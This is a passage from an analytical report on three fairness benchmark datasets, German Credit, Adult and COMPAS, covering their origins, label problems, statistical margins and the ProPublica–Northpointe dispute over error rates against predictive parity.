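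Comparing two methods on the same test set is somewhat more precise than this, because both are tested on the same people and part of the error cancels out. Repeating the experiment with many random splits also helps, but every split draws on the same 190 young borrowers. Even if all 190 were used as test cases in turn, the margin of error for their approval rate would be about 7 percentage points.

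German Credit has too few borrowers to give reliable estimates for smaller groups. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) treats sex, foreign-worker status and four age bands as protected in the dataset. Combining all three would produce 16 groups, with the 37 foreign workers split among eight of them. Even for young borrowers as a whole, a margin of error of 3 points would require about 1,020 young people in the test set, more than the dataset's total number of borrowers.

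## What does Adult measure, and how much depends on its $50,000 line?

Adult has almost 49 times as many rows as German Credit, and its column for sex does record sex. Its weak point is the target label. Adult measures how well a model can tell which working Americans in a 1994 survey had an income above $50,000. Nobody makes that prediction in order to decide anything. The gap between groups and the accuracy lost by closing it also depend heavily on where the income line is set.

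### From a census survey to a benchmark

The Current Population Survey (CPS) is a monthly survey of about 60,000 American households that the government uses to calculate the unemployment rate. A yearly supplement collects further details, including income. Barry Becker extracted Adult from the March 1994 supplement. He and Ronny Kohavi, both of the computer company Silicon Graphics, donated it to the UCI repository in 1996. According to UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996), Becker kept people over 16 who worked at least one hour a week and had an adjusted gross income above $100 and a survey weight above 1. This left 48,842 people. The 14 attributes cover age, sex, race, native country, education (in two columns), marital status, family role, type of employer, occupation, weekly hours, capital gains, capital losses and survey weight.

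Kohavi and Becker wanted to compare prediction methods. In their notes, which University of Toronto's *The Adult dataset* reproduces, they call Adult a "hard domain with a nice number of records" and list error rates between 14% and 21% for 16 methods. Predicting that nobody earns more than $50,000 is wrong about 24% of the time, so the best method improved on that by only about 10 percentage points.

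About 7% of the rows lack an entry for employer type, occupation or native country. Many researchers delete these 3,620 rows, but the class shares in the notes imply that about 13% of the people in them are above the $50,000 line, compared with 25% of everyone else. The Census Bureau capped capital gains at $99,999 to protect people's identities.

Fabris and colleagues consider the precise meaning of the weight column, "fnlwgt", unclear, although they know that Census Bureau statisticians used it to turn the sample into population estimates. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) recommends keeping it for such estimates and leaving it out of the model's inputs. Weighting barely changes the share of people in the training file who are above the $50,000 line, which is 24.1% before weighting and 23.9% after.

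### Rebuilding the dataset from census records

For 25 years, users knew only that Adult came from the "1994 Census database", which could have meant several products. In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt and colleagues identified the source and rebuilt the data, although they had more than 400 candidate variables from the 1994 supplement and no record of which ones Becker had used.

They worked through Adult one column at a time, searching for census variables that might correspond to each column and using the survey's documentation to translate the codes. They accepted a variable only if every row of Adult exactly matched a census record on that variable and on all the columns they had already identified.

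Thirteen of the 15 columns (the 14 attributes and the label) passed this test. Native country matched once they treated Russia and Guyana as "unknown", and the weight never matched exactly. Because they couldn't apply Becker's condition on the weight, they got 49,531 people, 689 more than Adult. The near-complete match is strong evidence that they had found the right source. Their version also includes each person's income in dollars, which the public file lacks.

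### Whose income the label describes

Ding and colleagues describe the label as individual income, but older documentation gives some reason to doubt this. After Adult, Kohavi and Terran Lane released a larger dataset from the same survey. They write in their notes in UCI's *Census-Income Database* (2000) that the larger dataset's label came from total personal income, whereas Adult's came from adjusted gross income, a tax figure that excludes items such as certain pension contributions.

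According to IPUMS CPS, which distributes the survey's data, the Census Bureau estimated adjusted gross income with a model that simulates tax returns, rather than asking people for it. The capital gains and losses came from the same model. Taxable gains count towards adjusted gross income, so for the few people with large gains, the capital gains column nearly determines whether they are above the $50,000 line.

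According to IPUMS CPS's *UH_AGI_A1*, the value for 1992 to 2010 comes from the head of the tax filing unit, so a married couple who filed together would have one figure between them. If Adult's label came from this field, a man with a $30,000 salary whose wife earned the same could count as having an income of $60,000. If the file credited the whole amount to him, his wife would have failed Becker's $100 condition and been left out of the data. That might help explain why Adult contains 32,650 men and only 16,192 women (*Shapley meets Rawls*, 2026), when women were nearly half of the American workforce at the time.

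This explanation is an inference from the documentation and would need to be checked against the original records. If it is right, part of the sex gap in Adult reflects how tax records treat couples rather than a gap in pay.

### A prediction that nobody acts on

Predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 leads to no decision, unlike predicting repayment or rearrest. Fabris and colleagues call the task "contrived" and see little social use for it. Demographic parity compares how often each group receives the favourable prediction, but in Adult neither prediction benefits anyone.

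Researchers often imagine a decision that the income prediction could inform. *FADE* (2021) proposes using it to decide whether to issue a loan. *Few-Shot Fairness* (2024) defends the task more broadly, on the grounds that income predictions can help assess creditworthiness, set insurance premiums and design welfare programmes.

The same gap can hurt a group in one of these uses and favour it in another. Suppose a model correctly identifies 60 of 100 high-earning men and 45 of 100 high-earning women. If a bank lends only to predicted high earners, the gap hurts women, since 55 of them miss out on a loan, compared with 40 of the men. If a welfare office uses the same predictions to turn away people who do not need help, the gap favours women, since 55 of them still receive benefits. Nothing in the dataset makes either use more appropriate. In *FairCompass* (2023), an imagined auditor at a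 financial institution selects an income below $50,000 as the favourable outcome, but the stated reason, that people with higher incomes get larger loans, seems to support the opposite choice.

The loan scenario also fits Adult poorly because a bank wants to know whether a customer will repay, not whether she earns more than $50,000. The bank can also ask for her payslips instead of guessing her income from her age and marital status. A fairness intervention that achieves demographic parity on Adult makes the model label equal shares of women and men as high earners, but it doesn't raise anyone's pay.

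Researchers accept the task anyway because they mostly want to compare methods, which doesn't require anyone to act on the prediction. Ding and colleagues distinguish this purpose from social scientists' use of census data to study inequality. The British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) chose Adult for a finance example because it is open, well known and common in the fairness literature.

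That is a reasonable defence of Adult as a laboratory test if the results don't depend on an arbitrary detail of the task. A bank can, in principle, derive its approval threshold from its costs, but the $50,000 line isn't tied to any decision, so there is no similar reason to prefer it to $25,000 or $40,000.

### Why models are most accurate for women and Black people

The $50,000 line was high, at nearly twice the median income of $26,000. Ding and colleagues place it at the 76th percentile of income overall, the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. They present these as percentiles for the United States, but the figures also fit the people who passed Becker's filters, since 76.07% of Adult's rows are at or below the line.

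Ding and colleagues then trained a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted facts about a person and converts the total into a probability. Its predictions were correct for 85% of people overall, but for 91.4% of Black people and 92.7% of women. This is unusual, because models often make more mistakes for historically disadvantaged groups.

A rule that predicts nobody earns more than $50,000 would be right for about 89% of women and 88% of Black people, because $50,000 falls at about those percentiles of their incomes. The last column of the table shows how much more accurate the model is than that rule. The figures for men are calculated from the others.

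| | At or below $50,000, so right if the answer is always "no" | Accuracy of logistic regression | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 76% | 85% | 9 points |
| Black people | 88% | 91.4% | about 3 points |
| Women | 89% | 92.7% | about 4 points |
| Men | about 70% | about 81% | about 11 points |

By this standard, the model is least useful for the groups for which it looks most accurate. True positive rates show the same pattern. A stronger model that Ding and colleagues trained on the reconstructed data was right 86.4% of the time overall, but it recognized only 46.5% of Black high earners, against 58.0% of white ones. An AI risk assessment that reported only accuracy by group would make the system appear to work better for Black people, even though it misses more than half of those with high incomes.

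### Moving the line while incomes stay the same

If a town has 100 working men and 100 working women whose incomes never change, and a model always correctly predicts who earns above the line, the model's "yes" rate for each group is the share of that group above the line.

| Income line | Men above | Women above | Demographic parity gap | Women's rate as a share of men's | Accuracy lost by forcing parity | Equal opportunity gap afterwards |
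|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 90 | 80 | 10 points | 89% | 5 points | 6 points |
| $25,000 | 65 | 35 | 30 points | 54% | 15 points | 23 points |
| $50,000 | 30 | 10 | 20 points | 33% | 10 points | 33 points |
| $70,000 | 12 | 2 | 10 points | 17% | 5 points | 42 points |

Moving the line from $50,000 to $25,000 raises the gap from 20 points to 30, although nobody's pay has changed and the model still makes no mistakes. The lower line moves 25 women, including one who earns $30,000, and 35 men from the "no" group to the "yes" group.

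How the disparity changes with the income line also depends on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. The gap is 10 points at both $10,000 and $70,000, but women are 89% as likely as men to get a "yes" at the lower line and only 17% as likely at the higher one. For the same town, a paper using differences could correctly report that the disparity peaks near the middle of the income range, and one using ratios that it keeps worsening as the line rises.

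The last two columns show what happens when the model must reach parity halfway between the two rates. At $25,000, it must classify 50 men and 50 women as above the line. It therefore misclassifies 15 men who are above the line and 15 women who are below it. Those 30 errors among 200 people lower accuracy by 15 points. At $50,000, the same policy produces 20 errors.

Adjusting the model for parity also violates equal opportunity. With the line at $50,000, the adjusted model predicts a high income for 20 people in each group. These include all ten high-earning women but only 20 of the 30 high-earning men, so the true positive rates differ by 33 percentage points. Raising the line widens this gap because the ratio between the groups' base rates grows.

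### Three fairness interventions at different lines

Ding and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on their reconstructed data, with imperfect models. They moved the line from $6,000 to about $70,000 and, at each position, trained a new model on 32,094 people and tested it on 13,755. Each model was a gradient boosted decision tree, a form of boosting whose simple rules are small yes-or-no flowcharts. The researchers measured each model's accuracy and the gaps between men and women.

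They then added three fairness interventions in turn, each aimed at demographic parity. The first, from *Learning Fair Representations*, re-encodes people's records before training, the second limits the gap between groups during training, and the third adjusts the decisions for each group afterwards.

Without any intervention, accuracy and both gaps varied substantially with the line. With the interventions, reaching parity reduced accuracy much more near $25,000 than near $50,000. Part of the reason may be that, as in the imaginary town, the groups' base rates are furthest apart near the middle of the income range, so an intervention has to change more answers. A researcher who tests only at $50,000 may therefore conclude that fairness requires little loss of accuracy, when a line near the median would have shown a much larger loss.

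The relation between the fairness measures also changed with the line. When the method that works during training enforced demographic parity, the equal opportunity gap grew steadily as the line rose (last column of the table). Ding and colleagues repeated the experiment with equal opportunity as the goal, using the two methods that can target it, and again found that the loss of accuracy varied substantially with the line.

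A ranking of the three methods at $50,000 is therefore evidence about that line only. At high lines, ranking them on equal opportunity may be impossible, because so few people are above the line that the margins of error for the true positive rates become too wide to compare the methods.

Ding and colleagues tuned the re-encoding method for the best results at $50,000, then used the same settings everywhere. The method might have done better at $25,000 with settings chosen for that line, so its results mix the effect of the line with the effect of tuning, which complicates the comparison with other methods. Tuning doesn't explain the whole pattern, because the method that works during training ran with its default settings and was also sensitive to the line.

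Researchers can easily confuse the income line with the decision threshold, which is the score a prediction must reach to count as "yes". *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) tests a fairness method at nine decision thresholds, from 0.1 to 0.9, and finds that on Adult its measure of unfairness is never worse than under ordinary training. That is a useful check, but every test still predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. The paper's default threshold of 0.5 also assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad, which nobody can judge because Adult's predictions aren't tied to a decision.

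The share of people above the line also depends on the filters used to select them. *Smallset Timelines* (2022) compares two sets of filters on newer census data for California, with the line at $36,000 in both cases. The share of women above the line is 43.8% with one set and 29.4% with the other.

### What the census data do well

The Census Bureau collected the data carefully, so these problems have other causes. Trained, paid interviewers visited or telephoned households that statisticians had sampled to represent the country, and entered the answers on laptops. Participation was voluntary. The Bureau also documented its variables thoroughly, which is why Ding and colleagues could rebuild Adult decades later.

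Adult's size is another advantage. The standard test file has 16,281 people, including about 5,400 women. About 590 of these women earn more than $50,000, so a true positive rate of 50% for women has a margin of error of about 4 points. For Black people, with about 190 high earners, the margin is about 7 points. Both margins are much smaller than the one for young borrowers in German Credit, and they would shrink further if the line were nearer the median, because more people would be above it.

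The survey's strengths do more to support Adult's inputs and sample than its prediction task. Kohavi and Becker chose the $50,000 line, and researchers can now choose another. *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (2025) uses the reconstructed Adult with the median as its default line and repeats its tests at other lines. Fairlearn's *acs income*, a newer census dataset, gives income in dollars so that users can choose their own line.

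Many researchers still use the $50,000 line. Ding and colleagues made it the default in their replacement for Adult, part of the Folktables collection, so that the new dataset could stand in for the original. But the share of people above the line has changed. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) uses the replacement with Californian data from 2018, in which 41.1% of people are above $50,000, compared with 24% in Adult.

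## What can the COMPAS data show about predictions of reoffending?

The COMPAS data can show how one commercial tool's scores compared with later arrests in one Florida county. They are much weaker evidence of who committed new crimes, and they cannot show whether the scores made judges' decisions fairer.

### The tool and the dataset

COMPAS is a questionnaire with a secret scoring formula. ProPublica reported in 2016 that its maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), bases the scores on 137 questions. Defendants answer some of them, and the other answers come from criminal records. In Broward County, Florida, each defendant assessed before trial received at least three scores, for the risks of a new offence, of violence and of missing court. The scores run from 1 to 10 and rank the defendant against a reference group, so a 5 does not mean a 50% chance of the predicted outcome. Northpointe calls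 scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

ProPublica's journalists built the dataset and explain their method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. They used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 pretrial cases because the county used the tool mainly to decide whom to release before trial. They then downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website, up to 1 April 2016, and looked for new arrests within two years of the score. They did not count traffic tickets or arrests for missing court.

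Researchers usually use one of two extracts from this material. The two-year file has 7,214 defendants. A smaller extract of 6,172 leaves out people whose score the journalists could not match to a criminal case. The smaller extract includes 5,278 Black or white defendants, which presumably explains the row count in Asiaee and Aryan's experiments.

Both extracts include each defendant's age, sex, race, criminal history and current charge, but leave out the answers to most of the 137 questions. A new model trained on them therefore cannot substitute for COMPAS.

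### What ProPublica found

ProPublica treated a medium or high score as a prediction of a new arrest within two years. A false positive is therefore a person who scored medium or high but was not arrested again in that time, and a false negative is a person who scored low but was arrested again.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People in the two-year file | 3,696 | 2,454 |
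| Had a new arrest (base rate) | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
| False positive rate: medium or high score among people with no new arrest | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| False negative rate: low score among people with a new arrest | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| New arrest among people with a medium or high score | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |
| New arrest among people with a low score | 532 of 1,522 (35%) | 461 of 1,600 (29%) |

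COMPAS fails equalized odds by a wide margin. Black defendants who were not rearrested were almost twice as likely as white ones to have received a medium or high score, and white defendants who were rearrested were far more likely than Black ones to have received a low score.

Differences in criminal history explain part of the gap. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) found that, among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high. The remaining difference could come from answers missing from the dataset, such as those about work or education, so it does not prove that the formula uses race.

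### The replies

Dieterich and two colleagues at Northpointe replied in 2016 with a different comparison. They calculated the share of people with a given rating who were later arrested again. For medium and high scores together, it was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. Chouldechova calls equality on this measure predictive parity. It would appeal to a judge, who knows a defendant's score but not what he will do, and needs the score to mean the same thing whatever his race.

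Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, three criminal justice specialists, made a similar case in September 2016 in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They applied the standards that psychologists use to check educational tests for bias. They first tested whether COMPAS ranks Black and white defendants equally well. If we randomly pick one defendant who was arrested again and one who was not, the first has the higher score about 69% of the time among white defendants and 70% among Black defendants. They then tested whether race helps to predict a new arrest once the score, age and sex are known, and found no significant effect.

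The same analysis shows that a score can be calibrated by race but not by sex. At the same score and age, women had about 40% lower odds of a new arrest than men. ProPublica had already found that 47.5% of the women with high scores had a new arrest within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men. Northpointe offered a separate scale for women, but Broward County did not use it.

Flores and colleagues also criticized ProPublica's method. Their complaint about one statistical test is fair, because ProPublica treated a result as meaningful when it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, even with over 10,000 defendants. But the table of errors does not depend on that test.

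They also objected to merging medium and high scores, and recalculated the error rates with only high scores counted as predictions of a new arrest. The false positive rates fell to 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. As with the income line in Adult, moving the threshold narrowed the gap between the groups, from 20 percentage points to 9, but raised the ratio, from about 1.9 to 2.9.

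They also objected that Northpointe had designed the recidivism scale for people on probation or parole, not for defendants awaiting trial. If so, the audit tested the tool on people it wasn't designed for, but Broward County was using it on those people too. In an AI risk assessment of the county's system, this mismatch would be a finding about the system rather than a reason to discard the audit.

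### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova proved that an imperfect tool cannot have both equal predictive values and equal error rates in two groups with different base rates.

Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*, so that *pN* of them have a new arrest. FNR is the false negative rate, so the tool gives a medium or high score to *pN*(1 − FNR) of them. These are the true positives. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a medium or high score who have a new arrest. For each true positive there are therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. Dividing the number of false positives by the (1 − *p*)*N* people with no new arrest gives the false positive rate:

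FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the last two factors are equal. Their false positive rates can then be equal only if their base rates are equal or the tool produces no false positives. Two invented groups of 1,000 people, both with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35, show the size of the effect.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
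| New arrest | 500 | 400 |
| New arrest, and medium or high score (65%) | 325 | 260 |
| All with a medium or high score, if 60% of them have a new arrest | 542 | 433 |
| Medium or high score but no new arrest | 217 | 173 |
| No new arrest | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

The 14-point gap has two sources. The tool flags more people in the group with the higher base rate, and since 40% of those flagged in either group have no new arrest, it wrongly flags more people in that group. That group also has fewer people without a new arrest, so those wrongly flagged make up a larger share of them.

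Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result for the scores themselves at about the same time. Except in special cases, if a score is calibrated, its average cannot be equal across groups both among people who have the outcome and among people who do not.

Under both results, the Broward gap could have been larger or smaller than it was. A designer can choose which errors to equalize, but each choice has a drawback. Chouldechova calculates the effect of lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to that of white defendants while holding the predictive value at 59% for both. COMPAS would have to give a low score to about 70% of the Black defendants who were later arrested again, up from 28%. A court could instead accept unequal predictive values and set a different cut-off for each race, but then it would treat two people with the same score differently.

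How much each kind of error matters depends on how a court uses the score. In a simplified version of Chouldechova's sentencing model, a medium or high score adds six months to a sentence. Among people who would not have been arrested again, Black defendants would then serve an average of 2.7 extra months and white defendants 1.4. If the score instead gave people access to drug treatment or job training, those wrongly scored as medium or high risk would receive help they did not need, and those wrongly scored as low risk would miss help they needed.

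Writers still discuss this conflict. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the Broward figures to explain how one instrument can be both fair and unfair. *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (2025) combines two measures of accuracy with one of equal opportunity. It shows that the overall verdict on COMPAS depends on how much weight each measure gets, and those weights cannot be calculated.

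The proof also takes the base rates as given. The base rates in the Broward data are doubtful, partly because the file contains a mistake and partly because arrests are an imperfect measure of reoffending.

### The mistake in the two-year file

ProPublica's criminal records end on 1 April 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 could have a full two years of follow-up. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, plotted the defendants by the date of their score and found that all 998 people scored after that cut-off had a new arrest.

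The journalists had kept anyone with two years of follow-up or a new arrest within two years. For example, a defendant who received a score in October 2014 and had a new arrest in March 2015 would stay in the file. Another defendant scored that same month, with no new arrest by April 2016, would drop out because the journalists could observe him for only 18 months. Barenstein removed the 998 people who had been kept despite having less than two years of follow-up and recalculated the results.

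| | Original two-year file | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|
| People | 7,214 | 6,216 |
| New arrest within two years, everyone | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| Base rate, Black defendants | 51% | 43% |
| Base rate, white defendants | 39% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value, Black defendants | 63% | 55% |
| Positive predictive value, white defendants | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate, Black defendants | 45% | 45% |
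| False positive rate, white defendants | 23% | 23% |

The correction does not change the false positive rates, because they cover only people with no new arrest and all 998 extra people had one. The false negative rates barely change, since the extra people had much the same scores as others with new arrests. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds.

Northpointe's argument fares slightly worse. The gap in predictive values grows from about 4 points to about 6. In the original file, a 95% margin of error of about 4 points makes the gap hard to tell from chance, whereas in the corrected file the gap exceeds its margin. The absolute level changes more. Among white defendants with a medium or high score, slightly fewer than half had a new arrest. (A gap of this kind need not mean that the score is miscalibrated. Black defendants with medium or high scores tend to have higher scores within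 that range, so more of them would have a new arrest even if each single score meant the same for both races.)

Neither Northpointe nor Flores and colleagues noticed the mistake, although both reanalysed the data. A model trained on the uncorrected file will overestimate everyone's risk. The mistake affects comparisons of false positive rates least, but any result that depends on base rates or predictive values needs the correction.

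### Wrong matches and missing facts

The journalists linked scores to criminal records by first name, last name and date of birth. When they checked a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the links were wrong, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. If the same rate holds in the two-year file, about 270 of the 7,214 people have the wrong criminal history. Some would appear to have a new arrest that belongs to somebody else, and others would be missing one of their own. An error of this size could not produce the 21-point gap between the groups' false positive rates, but it matters for papers that report differences of a point or two between methods.

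A more serious gap is that the dataset does not clearly show whether defendants awaited trial in jail or at liberty after they were scored, as Fabris and colleagues note. Researchers who want to know what would have happened under a different decision have to infer the original decision from jail dates, and they can reasonably do so in different ways.

### Does a low score mean the same thing for both races?

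*Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (Han, Greenewald and Shah, 2025) is a new analysis of the Broward records that bears directly on calibration. It follows 8,690 Black and white defendants from their first release until a new arrest, a return to custody for some other reason, or the end of the records. Its method, survival analysis, avoids the problem of unequal follow-up by including each defendant for as long as he could be observed. A defendant with 18 months of records contributes 18 months, whether or not he has a new arrest.

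Within each risk category, they compared the number of new arrests among people of each race up to each date with the number expected if both races had the same chance of arrest. To see how large a difference could arise by luck, they shuffled the race labels 2,000 times and repeated the calculation each time.

Among people with low scores, Black defendants had new arrests sooner and more often than white defendants. The difference was statistically detectable after about nine months and reached 6.5 percentage points. It remained when the researchers compared only people with the same score from 1 to 4, and when they moved a random tenth of the low-scoring Black defendants into the medium category and a tenth of the medium-scoring white defendants into the low category. They found no significant difference among people with medium or high scores, although the high category had only 396 white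 defendants, too few to rule out a modest difference.

This result seems to contradict Flores and colleagues, who found no effect of race at a given score. But they tested for a single effect across all ten scores, which could hide a difference confined to the lower ones. Their own figures also show a difference among defendants with low scores, with 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants having a new arrest.

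One possible explanation is that COMPAS underestimates the risk of low-scoring Black defendants, the reverse of the complaint that made the tool famous. Han and colleagues suggest another, that people with equal scores return to unequal circumstances, with different access to housing, work and support. They also mention that police may watch some people more closely after release. The dataset cannot separate these explanations, because it records arrests but not what led to them.

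### Arrests and crimes

Jacobs and Wallach pointed out that a new arrest is a proxy label for a new offence. Many offences do not lead to an arrest. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that in 2015 police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Many people who committed a new crime in Broward County must therefore be recorded in the data as not having reoffended.

If police caught the same share of offenders in every group, using arrests to measure reoffending would mostly lower the base rates. Unequal policing can create an apparent fairness gap where none exists. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people in each of two invented groups commit a new crime, and that a tool flags 60% of those who do and 20% of those who don't, so it satisfies equalized odds for reoffending. Now suppose that police arrest 80% of the offenders in one group and 60% in the other, regardless of their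 scores.

| | Closely policed group | Less closely policed group |
|---|---|---|
| Commit a new crime | 500 | 500 |
| Have a new arrest | 400 | 300 |
| Have no new arrest | 600 | 700 |
| Flagged, with no new arrest | 160 | 220 |
| False positive rate measured by arrests | 27% | 31% |
| False positive rate measured by crimes | 20% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value measured by arrests | 60% | 45% |
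| Positive predictive value measured by crimes | 75% | 75% |

The tool passes both ProPublica's test and Northpointe's when reoffending is measured by crimes committed, but fails both when it is measured by arrests. The groups truly reoffend at the same rate, so the conflict in Chouldechova's proof arises only when arrests are used in place of crimes.

In this example, the label makes the tool look harsher on the less closely policed group. If Black offenders in Broward were more likely to be caught than white ones, and nothing else differed, the real gap in false positive rates could be larger than the recorded one. But the direction of the error depends on assuming that arrest is unrelated to the score. Police may pay more attention to people with long records, who also get high scores, and wrongful arrests add the opposite error by recording people as reoffending when they did not. Correcting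 the label would require knowing how large these effects were.

A common remedy is to restrict the label to violent crime, on the theory that police respond to serious violence more evenly. But Bao and colleagues cite research showing that arrest rates for violent offences still vary with the offender's race. Criminologists sometimes check arrest data by asking people about their own offending, but ProPublica had no such self-reports.

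Past arrests are also an input to most risk assessment instruments. If police arrest people in one neighbourhood for trivial things, those people start with longer records, get higher scores and then have more new arrests. The predictions will look accurate because the same policing shaped both the input and the outcome.

The label also poorly matches the decision that the Broward scores were meant to inform. Bao and colleagues explain that American courts accept few reasons for jailing someone before trial, chiefly the risks of flight and of violent crime. The usual label counts any new misdemeanor arrest within two years, a period that often extends well past the end of the original case. When ProPublica tested the separate violence score, only 20% of the people with a medium or high score had a new arrest for a violent offence. ProPublica did not test the score that predicts failure to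 appear in court.

### Defendants whose outcomes nobody saw

Someone in jail has little opportunity to commit a new crime outside, so researchers can observe reoffending only among people whom a judge released. This problem is known as selective labels.

Suppose that judges see 100 defendants in each of two groups, and that 54 in each group would have a new arrest if released. In the first group, judges detain 60 people, including 42 of the 54 who would have a new arrest. Of the 40 people released, 12 have a new arrest, or 30%. In the second group, judges detain only 20 people, 16 of whom would have had a new arrest. Of the 80 released, 38 have one, or 48%. The second group has a much higher recorded rate, although the rate would be the same in both groups if everyone were released. A model trained on these records would learn the gap as a difference between the defendants, when it results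 from the judges' decisions about whom to detain.

The problem is probably milder in the Broward file than in data that cover only the period before trial. ProPublica tried to exclude time in custody from the two years, so a defendant who spent a month in jail could still enter the file after his release. Defendants who went to prison for long periods mostly could not, unless they had a new arrest. Time in jail may also have changed what happened to people after their release. Bao and colleagues point to evidence that even short periods of incarceration do serious harm. A new arrest might then partly result from the decision that the score was meant to guide.

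### From a fair score to a fair decision

Even if the COMPAS data recorded reoffending perfectly, they would not show how judges use the predictions. Bao and colleagues argue that the use of a risk assessment instrument affects fairness at least as much as its formula does. Most places give judges the final say, and studies have found that many judges ignore the instrument's recommendations, including where the stated goal was to reduce the jail population. Some studies suggest that judges depart from the recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

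In a hypothetical court, an instrument recommends release for 70 of 100 white defendants and 70 of 100 Black defendants. The judge detains everyone the instrument advises her to detain, but she also detains 10% of the white defendants and 30% of the Black defendants it recommends for release. In total, she detains 37 white defendants and 51 Black defendants. Her decisions therefore violate demographic parity, even though the instrument's recommendations satisfy it.

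Local officials also decide what a score should lead to. Bao and colleagues report that the predicted chance of a new arrest for a "high-risk" person ranged from 10% to 42% across tools. The guidelines for the Public Safety Assessment, another widely used tool, advise against using it to recommend detention. But Cook County, Illinois, recommended detention for people with the highest score when it adopted the tool in 2015.

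The choice of cut-off has large effects in the Broward data too. *Code is law* (Engel, Linhardt and Schubert, 2025) calculates what would happen to 1,440 defendants if a judge jailed everyone at or above a given score.

| Jail everyone with a score of | Jailed, although they had no new arrest | Released, although they had one |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 577 | 73 |
| 7 or more | 239 | 275 |

A cut-off of 9 would produce the fewest mistakes in total. Engel and colleagues conclude that lower cut-offs are biased against defendants in general, and that the labels "low", "medium" and "high" hide this from judges. The conclusion depends on treating a preventable crime and an unnecessary jail term as equally bad. The more weight someone gives to preventing crime relative to protecting liberty, the lower the cut-off they will choose. The researchers accept this and argue that a legislature, not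 a software company, should make the choice.

They also trained a model to correct the scores for maximum accuracy. More than two-thirds of its decisions were right, but a court that followed them would have released 82% of the people who had no new arrest and jailed only 39% of the people who had one.

The COMPAS dataset cannot be used to determine whether the tool made outcomes more or less equal than they would otherwise have been, which may be the most practical question for a county. It lacks a clear record of judges' decisions and has no comparison group whom judges assessed without COMPAS. Chouldechova and Flores et al. both cite a long line of research in which statistical tools predict behaviour better than professionals do. A biased tool might still improve on the decisions of a more biased judge, or it might give that judge a respectable reason for decisions she would have made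 anyway.

### An audit that became a benchmark

Bao and colleagues advise fairness researchers to stop using COMPAS as a generic benchmark for comparing algorithms. Understanding the data requires knowledge of local laws and practices, and readers may mistake the algorithm that scores best for a better way to run a court. Bao and colleagues accept some uses of criminal justice data, and they encourage researchers to work with specialists, document the datasets, and study how fairness methods behave when assumptions about the data are wrong.

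Some researchers accept the criticism and use the dataset anyway. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) improves a method that earlier researchers had demonstrated on COMPAS, and repeats their test so that the results can be compared. It presents its results as purely technical and warns that the data contain no reliable ground truth. This use is defensible, but it also gives later researchers a reason to repeat the test.

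The case for using the data is much stronger in research on COMPAS itself. Before 2016, there was little independent evidence on such tools. ProPublica cites a review of 19 risk assessment tools, which found that for most of them only one or two American studies had tested whether the tool worked, and that its developers had often done the testing. One of the reviewers could find no substantial body of American research on racial bias in the scores. The Broward records contain the real scores of thousands of defendants and what the police and courts recorded afterwards. They gave a practical example of a conflict between fairness measures that might otherwise have been discussed only in theory.

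ProPublica also published its data and calculations, so its critics could test its claims against the same records and Barenstein could find a mistake both sides had missed. Nobody outside Northpointe could check the scoring formula in the same way.

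## Which identities do the datasets record, and who is left out?

A fairness test can compare only the groups that the data distinguish. All three datasets record age, and Adult and COMPAS also have usable columns for sex and race. None has a column for religion, disability or sexual orientation. Researchers usually reduce the recorded groups to two, so people in the smaller groups often drop out of the test even though they are in the data.

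### What the columns contain

| | German Credit (1,000 people) | Adult (48,842 people) | COMPAS (6,172 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Combined with marital status, and unrecoverable | Men 32,650; women 16,192 | Men 4,997; women 1,175 |
| Race | Not recorded | White 41,762; Black 4,685; Asian or Pacific Islander 1,519; American Indian or Eskimo 470; other 406 | Black 3,175; white 2,103; Hispanic 509; other 343; Asian 31; Native American 11 |
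| Age | 19 to 75: 190 people aged 25 or under, 810 older | 17 to 90: among the 45,222 complete rows, 35,066 people aged 25 to 60 and 10,156 younger or older | Under 25: 1,347; 25 to 45: 3,532; over 45: 1,293 |
| Marital status | Four codes shared with sex: 50, 310, 548 and 92 people | Married to a civilian 22,379; never married 16,117; divorced 6,633; separated 1,530; widowed 1,518; spouse absent 628; married to a member of the armed forces 37 | Not in the usual files |
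| Native country | Not recorded | 41 countries: United States 43,832; elsewhere 4,153; missing 857 | Not recorded |
| Foreign worker | Yes 37; no 963 | Not recorded | Not recorded |

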